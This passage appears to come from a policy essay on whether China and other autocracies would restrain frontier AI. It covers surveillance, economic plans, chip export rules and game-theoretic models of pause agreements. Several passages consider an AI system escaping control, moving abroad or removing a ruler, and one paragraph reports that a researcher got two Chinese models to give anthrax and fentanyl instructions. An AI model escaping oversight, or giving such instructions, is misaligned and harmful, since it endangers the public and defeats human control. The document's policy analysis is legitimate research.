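Surveillance has also failed to prevent some very large protests. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest pandemic lockdowns, and within weeks the government drastically eased its restrictions. In Iran, street cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop the mass protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias. These cases are compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues, who studied local unrest. Facial recognition probably deters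 people who expect the police to single them out, but is less of a deterrent to people in a huge crowd.

### Chatbots that stray from the official line

A chatbot could weaken a ruler by telling citizens things that his censors would delete. Censors can remove a post once they find it, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question, and nobody can check all of them in advance. A chatbot also needs a vast amount of training text to be useful, and some of that text contains ideas the ruling party forbids. Developers can train the chatbot to avoid those ideas, but Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that an AI system can only simulate loyalty to a party or nation.

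So far the party seems to be coping. Chinese developers have to test their models on political questions, and the chatbots Colville tried mostly kept to the official line. An occasional disloyal answer in a private conversation is also less dangerous than a viral post, because would-be protesters need to know that others agree with them.

If chatbots did become a serious problem, the obvious remedies would be to improve the filters or, in the worst case, withdraw the product. Neither requires a less capable model. More capable models may even be easier to keep to the official line, since they are better at following complicated instructions.

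### Unemployment

Mass unemployment would be harder for an authoritarian government to deal with than chatbots that contradict it. Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that governments without elections often base their legitimacy on economic growth, and that AI could produce growth by reducing the need for human labour. The more successful the technology is, the more citizens the government has to manage who are out of work and disaffected.

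Veitch offers no data for this, and it is too early to say whether job losses from AI will cause unrest in any authoritarian country. But Sheehan reports that Chinese officials worry about it. Surveillance is also least effective against a grievance that millions of people share. On the other hand, people without jobs cannot strike, and a government that collected the profits from AI could spend some of them on the unemployed. The danger also varies between autocracies. In the smaller Gulf states, most workers are foreigners, whom the government can send home.

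A worried government would probably begin by limiting the use of AI in offices and factories to slow its adoption. It could keep a model out of call centres and still use it to design weapons. If companies got round the rules by downloading models, the government could stop laboratories from publishing them.

### Companies, police and soldiers

AI may also shift power towards those who build and operate it. Private companies do not seem to pose much threat to Beijing at present. Bequelin describes their dependence on officials for licences, credit and regulatory clarity. Jack Ma's long absence from public view after the state stopped Ant Group's share sale was a warning to other entrepreneurs. The facial-recognition contracts in Beraja and colleagues' data went to 1,095 companies, so the police did not have to rely on any one of them. Far fewer companies can build frontier AI, which gives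 each of them more leverage, but the state could take one over if it had to.

The ruler's own subordinates may be more dangerous. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' pandemic health codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. The codes needed little AI, but the episode shows how officials can use a system of control for their own purposes.

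More advanced automation could put the ruler at risk. A coup normally needs many officers and soldiers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or inform on the others. A commander with largely automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer accomplices. No known coup has worked this way, and people still do much of the work of political control. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), emphasises the neighbourhood committees, local party officials and police stations that China's government relies on.

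If a ruler feared his subordinates, he could divide control of AI between rival agencies or keep it in his own office. He might also forbid private companies, or even the army, to build the strongest models. This would restrain their AI capabilities, but he would still have strong reason to keep building such a model for himself.

### False information at the top

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes a danger that comes from trusting AI too much. Democratic governments learn that their policies are failing from elections, opposition parties and a free press, but a dictator silences many of the people who could tell him. Machine learning may not solve this problem, even though it can estimate what citizens think without asking them, because the ruler's ideology shapes what the system looks for and officials have reasons to manipulate its data. The system may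 then present the ruler's own prejudices to him as objective findings. If the police use it to choose whom to arrest, those arrests become training data and seem to confirm the original suspicion.

The essay's examples are mostly of officials deceiving Beijing without help from AI. Local authorities in Wuhan kept information about the first COVID-19 cases from the central government. In Xi's campaign against rural poverty, which he attributed partly to big data and AI, some officials moved villagers into city flats to meet their targets, and those villagers later fell back into poverty. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), a later piece by one of the essay's three writers, calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and recommends Eddie Yang's work as a proper quantitative test. Yang's argument supports one step in the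 process, that repression degrades the data, but does not establish that a ruler has made a serious mistake because of AI.

The danger of being misinformed is unlikely to lead a ruler to restrain AI, because a badly misinformed ruler does not know that he is. Misinformation could also make restraint less likely, because a laboratory that prefers to report good news may hide the incidents most likely to frighten him.

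### When rulers block a technology

Rulers have sometimes held back useful technology to protect their power. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a mathematical model of when they do so. A ruler taxes his citizens and can adopt a new technology at no cost. Adopting it multiplies output, and therefore his tax revenue, by a factor α greater than 1. The citizens then decide whether to replace him. They like being richer, but the technology also disturbs the arrangements that kept him in power, perhaps by enriching a rival group or causing unrest in places where he has few troops.

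The ruler's security depends on two further numbers. If he adopts the technology, his advantage over a challenger is μ, which is near zero when politics is very competitive and high when he is entrenched. If he refuses, his advantage is γμ, where γ is at least 1. A high γ means that adoption would cost him a lot of security. He adopts the technology if

α × P(½ + μ) ≥ P(½ + γμ − (α − 1)).

P turns the value in brackets into a probability by setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The left side is the ruler's chance of staying in power if he adopts, multiplied by the gain in revenue. The right side is his chance of staying in power if he refuses. It subtracts α − 1 because citizens have more reason to replace a ruler who withholds a valuable technology.

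Suppose a technology would raise output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and halve the ruler's advantage (γ = 2). A ruler with a moderate advantage (μ = 0.2) has a 70 percent chance of staying in power with the technology and an 80 percent chance without it. He blocks it because his expected revenue is lower with it (1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77) than without it (0.8). A ruler with very little advantage (μ = 0.05) adopts it, since his chances are 55 percent with the technology and 50 percent without. A highly entrenched ruler (μ = 0.5) also adopts it, because he is safe either way and wants the revenue. Blocking is most likely between these extremes, when a ruler is strong enough to survive without the technology but still afraid of losing power.

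Acemoglu and Robinson think the emperors of Russia and Austria were in this position in the early nineteenth century. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia's later industrialisation suggests that this fear was reasonable, since it brought social turbulence and ended in the revolution of 1905.

A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country is easier to invade. If the ruler with μ = 0.2 has an 88 percent chance of avoiding a successful invasion with the technology and an 80 percent chance without it, multiplying the earlier figures by these chances gives 0.68 for adopting and 0.64 for refusing, so he now adopts. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Russia began building railways on a large scale after losing the Crimean War, and that Japan industrialised rapidly after an American fleet arrived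 in Tokyo Bay in 1853. They admit these interpretations are speculative.

### Applying the model to AI

Surveillance AI does not fit the model. It makes a ruler harder to remove and also increases his revenue, so he has no reason to block it.

General-purpose AI is more like the railway. It could enrich new groups and put many people out of work, but the expected gains are so large that even a nervous ruler might adopt it. If α is 1.5 in the example above, the ruler with μ = 0.2 adopts the technology, because the left side is 1.05 and the right side is only 0.4. China's party also seems highly entrenched, and it faces a rival with better AI, so the model predicts that China will adopt AI. The party loosened its AI rules after the shocks of late 2022, which is consistent with this prediction.

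The Gulf monarchies are harder to explain. Acemoglu and Robinson find that rulers are more likely to block a technology when they receive large incomes that do not grow with it, such as rents from land or natural resources. This implies that oil monarchies should be wary of AI, yet Abu Dhabi is investing heavily in it. Its rulers may be secure enough not to see AI as a threat.

Real governments can also do more than adopt or refuse a new technology. Japan's leaders industrialised while strengthening the central state, and they left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government. China similarly encourages its AI laboratories while keeping them under political control.

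The model does not include the possibility that the technology itself could remove the ruler. One way to add this is to let λ be the chance that an AI system escapes control and removes him from power, and to multiply the left side of the inequality by 1 − λ. A ruler whose citizens would never replace him would then adopt the system if λ was no higher than 1 − 1/α. He would accept a risk of up to 9 percent if the system increased his revenue by 10 percent, and up to 50 percent if it doubled his revenue.

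These figures are much too high for most real rulers, because the ruler in the model cares only about income. A ruler who mainly wanted to stay in power would restrain AI development only if he thought his own AI endangered him more than a rival's AI did.

### Which fears rivals could share

A ruler can respond to most of these dangers by tightening his political control of AI without limiting its capabilities. Political control fails if an AI system acts independently and its operators cannot stop it. Veitch points out that authoritarian states rely on punishment and loyalty, and that AI agents respond to neither. The police cannot imprison a program, which may also be able to move to computers in another country. But they can punish its developers and cut the power to a data centre, so Veitch's argument applies only to systems capable enough to evade such measures. A ruler who believed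 his laboratories were close to building such a system would have a direct reason to limit capability.

If an authoritarian government restrains AI development to protect its own rule, rival governments have little reason to do the same. The United States loses nothing if a Chinese chatbot criticises the Communist Party. If China limited its models to prevent such criticism, the United States might welcome the decision and keep developing its own models. China's restraint could still be sincere, but it would not be the basis for an agreement on AI safety.

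An AI system that escaped human control could cross borders, so each government would have a reason to care about what the other was building. Both may also fear unemployment, but having the same kind of problem does not give them that reason. American job losses do not threaten the party's rule, and each country can decide for itself how quickly to automate.

The two governments would not need identical motives to agree on a limit. Beijing could want to protect the party and Washington the American public, as long as both thought the same systems were dangerous. But Beijing may judge danger partly by political loyalty. It might then want to restrict a harmless model that produced criticism of the party, while allowing a far more capable one that had so far followed instructions.

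## What restraint would cost in growth and influence

A government that capped its AI would give up whatever benefits it expected from stronger models. China's planners have published their expectations for AI in some detail, and most concern how widely people will use it rather than how capable it will become.

### What the plans ask of AI

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced a programme called "AI Plus" and told officials to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services, government and foreign cooperation (State Council, 2025). The target for smart devices and AI agents is a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, when the AI economy should be "a major growth pole". Such devices include phones and computers with AI built in, so China could come close to these targets with existing models.

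According to the English text in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the core digital industries, which include electronics and telecommunications as well as AI, should grow from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. If the economy grows by 4.5 percent a year, these industries must grow by about 7.6 percent a year to reach that share. The plan also calls for spending on research and development to rise by more than 7 percent a year. In 2025 this spending was 2.8 percent of a GDP of about 140 trillion yuan, or 3.9 trillion, so by 2030 it would reach at least 5.5 trillion. That total covers all research, from fusion to farm machinery, and none of the plan's 20 main indicators measures spending on large models.

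The government has good reason to want the growth. Its growth target for 2026, 4.5 to 5 percent, is the lowest since 1991, according to Beyond the Horizon's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026-2030*. The workforce is also ageing and shrinking. In 2025 the economy grew by 5 percent and output per worker by 6.1 percent, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1 percent. So AI Plus directs AI agents towards jobs that employers struggle to fill.

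But AI may do less for growth than the planners hope. They write that "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand is acute", meaning that China already makes more than its people buy. A factory that uses AI to produce more goods with fewer workers adds to the supply, and the workers it lays off will spend less. If weak demand is holding the economy back, limiting AI would reduce growth by less than expected from the productivity figures.

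### Racing or spreading

Observers disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence or mainly spreading existing AI through its economy. The official targets suggest the second. The South China Morning Post noted that the AI Plus directive stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the five-year plan, the writer Johanna Costigan similarly points out that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, and that the plan only encourages developers to explore "pathways" towards it. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine with human-like intelligence. Costigan thinks officials regard AGI as a goal worth some research, but not one to stake the economy on.

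In the same collection, Peterson Institute economist Martin Chorzempa gives some evidence of a race. He counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The planners write of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and their constant calls to accelerate remind Chorzempa of the Trump administration's. They also want feasibility studies for extremely large computing clusters, which would be useful for training frontier models. Chinese companies are trying to build such models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

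Much of this evidence is compatible because the state and the laboratories want different things. Officials reward adoption, while several companies pursue the frontier with the state's permission and some of its help. Counting mentions of AI shows that it has become a priority, but a government could mention AI 52 times and still care mostly about using it in factories. The second reading is therefore the better account of state policy, at least as of March 2026, when the plan came out. It is a weaker guide to future policy, because a government short of chips has an obvious reason to emphasise uses that need fewer of them, and *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion shows that the party's theorists were taking more powerful AI seriously by November.

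If China mainly wants to spread the use of AI, a limit on frontier training would sacrifice fairly little growth. Hospitals, factories and offices can use a trained model for years, and the limit would not stop them. Suppose that existing AI could raise China's output by 7.5 percent once everyone had adopted it, and that stronger models would bring the total gain to 10 percent. The limit would then reduce the gain by 2.5 percentage points.

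That difference affects how much danger a ruler would accept. In the extended version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a secure ruler who cared only about income would accept a 9 percent risk of losing power to an AI system in return for 10 percent more output. If existing AI could safely provide 7.5 points of that gain, he would accept a risk of only about 2.3 percent to get the rest from stronger models (1 − 1.075/1.10). This split is invented, and the result depends on it. If existing AI provided only 2.5 points, he would accept a risk of nearly 7 percent to get the rest.

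Nobody knows the real split, and AI can do more of the work as models improve. Leaders who expect AI to remain a useful industrial tool would give up little by capping it, but they would also see little reason to do so. If they believed in superintelligence, they would have a reason to stop but much more to lose.

### Influence abroad

Growth is only part of what Beijing wants from AI. Alex Colville writes in a late 2025 article for the China Media Project that the State Council's 2017 plan treated higher international standing as AI's main benefit, ahead of security and growth. Xi spoke in 2018 of a "lead goose effect", after the bird that sets the flock's course.

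The World AI Cooperation Organization is the most visible result. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way to slow the United States down, but it also gives China a following among poorer countries. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China in July 2026 to establish the organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group calls the organization China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather. These offers are modest, and China could fulfil them without training another frontier model.

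Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter more. Chinese ones appeal to developing countries because they often cost less to use than American models. They would still be cheap under a cap, but customers would have less reason to choose them if other countries' models kept improving. A company can replace a downloaded model much more easily than a power station or a telephone network, so China could lose this kind of influence quickly. An international cap would avoid the problem by holding back other countries' models too.

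Beijing could lose some of this influence if it limited the publication of strong models, even if the laboratories kept training them. Colville thinks open source is now so central to Chinese strategy that a reversal is impossible. That seems too strong, because in July 2026 officials discussed curbing foreign access to the best models. The companies were still publishing them in October, however.

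Safety rules, however, may help exports. Colville quotes an official commentary saying that version 2.0 of the safety framework will "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Colville also used a simple trick to get DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model to give instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl. A government that wanted to reassure foreign customers would fix faults like these first, and it could do so without making its models less capable.

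The military disadvantage is harder to estimate. The Strategist reported in 2024 that Xi wanted to use AI to take the armed forces through several stages of modernisation at once, and that Chinese military writers hoped to use it to influence the will of enemy commanders. Many military uses, such as recognising a vehicle in a drone's camera image, need only small models and could continue under a cap on frontier training. Cyberattacks and the planning of large operations probably benefit more from the strongest models. Beijing could exempt the army, but the United States would then have little reason to regard the cap as restraint. For a leadership preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, the military disadvantage may be a bigger obstacle than the loss of growth.

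### How far behind China is

The value of what China would give up also depends on how close it is to the frontier. CAISI estimates that it is eight months behind, and Asia Society estimates two or three. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang put the gap at six to 18 months in July. In October, researchers at DeepSeek privately estimated three to six months, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). The same month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record.

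The last figure is compatible with a gap of many months, because when the best models all score near the top of a test, a large difference in ability can appear as a few points. A lag of three to nine months is a reasonable summary for late 2026, and it may soon grow.

China is further behind in compute. Liang blames China's lag in AI mainly on limited computing power rather than a lack of talent. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in DigiChina's collection that the five-year plan is meant to get more out of the chips China has, in response to American controls. Officials want to connect data centres in a national network and send work to those with spare capacity. They also want companies to move from their own machines to large cloud services. About 28 percent of Chinese organisations use these services, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

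Chinese laboratories make up for some of the shortage through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated distillation of American models. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Beijing calls such accusations groundless. DeepSeek's researchers thought their lag could grow to nine months if distillation were cut off completely.

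tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets out of the United States, including smuggled chips. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers could go on copying the best American models available to them and would probably catch up with those fairly soon. After that they would have nobody to copy. Sceptics who expect China to overtake the United States during a pause need to show that it could keep up its pace with its own resources, which the current gap does not reveal.

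### Shortage is not restraint

Chinese companies could not import the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most deliveries of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

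"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 has roughly 16,000 units, so a Chinese company can rent about 750 of them before the rule applies. A training run that takes 35,000 H100s 100 days would take 750 of them almost 13 years. Companies can't easily avoid the limit by splitting the work between data centres, because linked data centres count as one.

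The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. This is a worst-case forecast, and some suppliers may still get licences. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November, but the release has been delayed. One source said that better defences against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

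If Moonshot does release models half as often, an outsider could mistake the result for the deliberate slowdown that Amodei proposes. But a laboratory under restraint that got more chips would leave some of them idle or use them for something other than a larger model. Chinese laboratories have instead looked for ways around the shortage. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design made it perform like a model three or four times larger. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who say the restrictions also give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips.

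If the chip shortage prevents Chinese laboratories from training models above a certain size, Beijing gives up nothing today by promising not to train them. The promise will restrict China only when its factories make enough good chips for the laboratories to break it. A limit that China accepted in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence of restraint than one it kept after the shortage had ended.

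### Who would pay, and who could press for it

Many Chinese officials have a stake in AI, though not necessarily in frontier AI. *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission*, translated by CSET, describes an AI programme for the energy industry that the planning agency runs with the national energy administration. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, also translated by CSET, describes a similar programme that calls for 1,000 model enterprises. Officials responsible for such targets would resist a rule that kept AI out of power stations or factories, but they would have much less reason to resist a cap on training as long as existing models remained available.

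Schaefer describes how local governments in China raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them or whether the grid could supply them. A province with a half-empty data centre wants customers, and companies that run existing models could fill the space. Colville argues that provinces and companies often put growth ahead of safety. But Beijing is now trying to control where data centres are built, and if it succeeds, it could also limit their construction.

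Companies that depend on training frontier models, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, would lose the most. Alibaba could cope better because it also sells cloud computing and designs chips. Charles Sun of Yale explains in DigiChina's collection how the state has tied the industry to its goals. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when public bodies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares to the public, and some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 percent. A sudden cap would hurt the companies, investors and banks, although the state could compensate them with contracts for deploying AI.

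All these groups could lobby against a cap only in private, as companies did over the generative AI rules in 2023. The groups that might want restraint are even weaker. Scientists disagree among themselves. Zeng Yi warns about superintelligence, while Gao Wen insists on development.

The Chinese public seems content with AI. Wang cites a KPMG survey in which 69 percent of respondents in China, but only 35 percent in the United States, said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Censorship makes the Chinese figure hard to interpret. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised surveillance and a planned national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People may complain about lost jobs, and a Chinese court has ruled that a company could not dismiss a man because AI had taken over his work, but such rulings restrict employers rather than AI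 laboratories.

Chinese regulators also tend to act late. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points to the five-year plan's call for "trigger-based regulation", under which officials let a technology develop, then intervene quickly once concrete risks appear. This approach works only where the state can correct a mistake afterwards, as it could with Ant Group.

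### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

These losses are specific to China. Russia would give up almost nothing by renouncing frontier training, because no Russian developer is near the frontier. Russia can download strong Chinese models, so it benefits when Beijing publishes them. Moscow might happily endorse a cap that slowed the United States. It would probably object more to limits on military use, since the drones it relies on in Ukraine need only small models. Russian support for a frontier cap would therefore be poor evidence that authoritarian governments are willing to sacrifice growth or influence for restraint.

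The Gulf monarchies have more at stake, but in a different part of the industry. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hope that AI will provide income after oil, and they are investing heavily in data centres. If training were capped, they would lose some customers, though they could rent the same machines to companies that run existing models. They also have little control over the decision, because both rely on American chips and both have long been in the groups of countries for which the November rule restores licence requirements. If a Gulf ruler announced a limit on frontier AI, it might be a condition Washington had set for supplying the chips.

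## When shared danger is enough for an agreement

A government that would gladly give up superintelligence if its rival did the same may still refuse to go first, even if both believe the technology could destroy them. Whether their shared fear leads to an agreement depends on what each would do if it knew the other had stopped, and on how confident it could be that the other had.

### Two kinds of race

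People who think an AI treaty is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces this puzzle to two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other betrays him, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray. If the AI race is like this, each government builds superintelligence whether or not its rival does, and a promise to stop is worthless unless someone enforces it.

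The alternative is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other helps, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone goes hungry. In an AI race like this, each government stops if it is sure the other will, and races if it expects the other to race. Neither has a reason to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep.

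*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two people who doubt that countries could trust each other to keep such an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks "breakout" from a treaty would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them. He says building a superintelligence would be the same act as using it, so a country that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that stopping makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

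According to the post, the chance of doom needed to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt depends on how bad doom is compared with how good victory is. A 10 percent chance is enough if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a 1 percent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

### A worked example

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a government values winning the race alone at 10 and mutual restraint at 4. It values both domination by a victorious rival and a catastrophe in which nobody controls the AI at −50, since a ruling party may see either as the end of its rule. Let q be the government's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning.

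| The government's choice | If the rival stops | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | −50 |
| Race | 10 − 60q | −20 − 30q |

Winning is worth 10, mutual restraint 4, and a catastrophe −50. A government that cheats undetected causes a catastrophe with probability q and otherwise wins, so cheating is worth 10(1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q. Restraint can therefore hold without inspection only if q is at least 10 percent, and below that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

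Stopping alone is worth −50 whatever q is, because the rival then either wins or causes the catastrophe. Racing is better for any q below 100 percent. A party that fears for its own rule has good reason to accept mutual restraint but no reason to stop while its rival carries on. Tegmark's first step, in which each country limits itself, therefore fails in this example unless a country's leaders expect the other side to follow.

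Even when q is above 10 percent, an agreement without inspection requires a great deal of trust. If q is 20 percent, cheating is worth −2 and an open race −26, so a government should stop only if it is at least 80 percent confident that its rival will stop too. It must be certain if q is exactly 10 percent, but needs only about 38 percent confidence if q is 50 percent. The forum post is right that fear of defeat does not affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But that fear does affect how much trust a stag hunt requires, so Ash's worry about a secret project remains serious.

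### Adding a chance of detection

Now let q be 5 percent. Undetected cheating is worth 7, which is better than the 4 from restraint. But suppose that the rival may discover the cheating, by whatever method, and that discovery leads to an open race with even odds. That race is worth −21.5. If p is the chance of detection, the government should comply when

4 ≥ 7(1 − p) − 21.5p,

which means that p must be at least about 11 percent.

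The shared danger contributes less to this result than one might expect. Even if neither government feared AI (q = 0), a 20 percent chance of detection would be enough, because each would fear losing the open race. A q of 5 percent roughly halves the required chance of detection, and a q of 10 percent removes the need for detection if each side trusts the other. An agreement held together mainly by fear of the rival would be voluntary but only partly based on safety.

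The leader is harder to deter from cheating. A government with 80 percent odds of winning an open race values that race at −4.4 and will comply only if the chance of detection is at least about 26 percent. For a laggard with 20 percent odds, about 7 percent is enough. A leader with odds above about 95 percent would rather race openly than accept the treaty. In this example the laggard has the most to lose if the treaty collapses, although Dodge and Hochberg expect the laggard to be the one that cheats.

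That result depends on the treaty being worth the same to both sides. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume instead that one state eventually wins even if both pause. In their model, a state can race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which makes its AI safe but slows it down. If both pause, the state that started ahead will probably win.

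For a contest in which the winner takes everything and small advantages usually decide the outcome, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that two evenly matched enemies can sustain a mutual pause if they value catastrophe at about −1.6 or lower, on a scale where defeat is 0 and a safe victory is 1. If one side has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will join a mutual pause even if it considers catastrophe barely worse than defeat, but the laggard will join only if it values catastrophe at −3.1 or lower. They call the case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races "subversion".

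So a laggard may be easier or harder to satisfy than the leader, depending on whether the agreement lets it catch up. Salib's prediction that China will reject permanent second place fits the second model. A treaty that promised China equality would be closer to the first, but it would give the United States more reason to refuse.

Roussel and colleagues also find that pausing alone can be rational when rivals are evenly matched and the payoff from catastrophe is about −8.9 or worse, because a state that pauses in their model still has about an 18 percent chance of finishing first and doing so safely. A government that abandoned superintelligence altogether would have no such chance.

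### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The example assumes that a government discovers cheating early enough to respond. If the cheat already has a 90 percent chance of winning the race that follows when it is discovered, the probability of detection needed to deter it rises from 11 to about 53 percent. If its chance of winning is above 95 percent, even certain detection will not deter it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this problem grows during a pause. If the leader halts, the follower needs longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests, because it made much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project could move faster every month. After a two-year pause, the follower could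 catch up in 5.7 months.

The less time there is to respond, the more inspection the two sides need. In Gan's example, the agreement ends after 18.9 months because inspection then costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that a long pause would need to limit the stock of chips as well as their use. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, an imagined agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause.

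The example also assumes that both governments have the same estimate of the danger, q. Suppose one puts it at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent. The first would not want to cheat on a partner it trusts. The second values undetected cheating at 8.8, and it would take about a 16 percent chance of detection to deter it. If the first knows this, it can't rely on the shared danger and has to insist on inspection. The less worried government therefore determines how strict the agreement must be. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone.

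A government may also assign a different q to its rival's project than to its own. If Chinese leaders thought their own engineers could control a superintelligence but American companies could not, more evidence of danger in American laboratories would give them another reason to finish first. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs to future work.

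Finally, the ruler may care less about catastrophe than his people do. If he expects to survive it in power, he might value it at −5 instead of −50. Undetected cheating is then worth 10 − 15q, and restraint without inspection requires a q of at least 40 percent. An engineered disease that killed many citizens but left the state standing might be such a danger, but an AI that removed the ruler would not be, because he would bear that loss himself.

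He may also hope for something unusual from winning. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that superintelligence could save a decision-maker from dying of old age. If this made winning worth 50 to an elderly ruler, q would have to reach 46 percent before restraint could hold without inspection. An elected president might have the same hope but would have to overrule more people to act on it.

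### Why published models disagree

Published models disagree mostly because they differ in what players may choose and how badly they can lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives its teams no option to stop. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus precautions builds the first AI. A disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer precautions.

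In one case of the model, two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and dropping all precautions helps a team in the race as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. With two teams that are only half as hostile, it is zero. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own skill, or everyone's, the chance rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak or has a close rival has more reason to drop precautions.

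Armstrong and colleagues explain why rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but their model can't show whether rivals would agree to stop. In the model, fully hostile teams consider a rival's success no better than disaster. A government that considered human extinction far worse than defeat would be more cautious than these teams.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do consider stopping. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. People often use these assumptions to justify a race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to be at the winner's mercy might attack first. A system able to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to build it would make escape more likely. Even if the system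 obeyed, the few people who controlled it could seize power at home.

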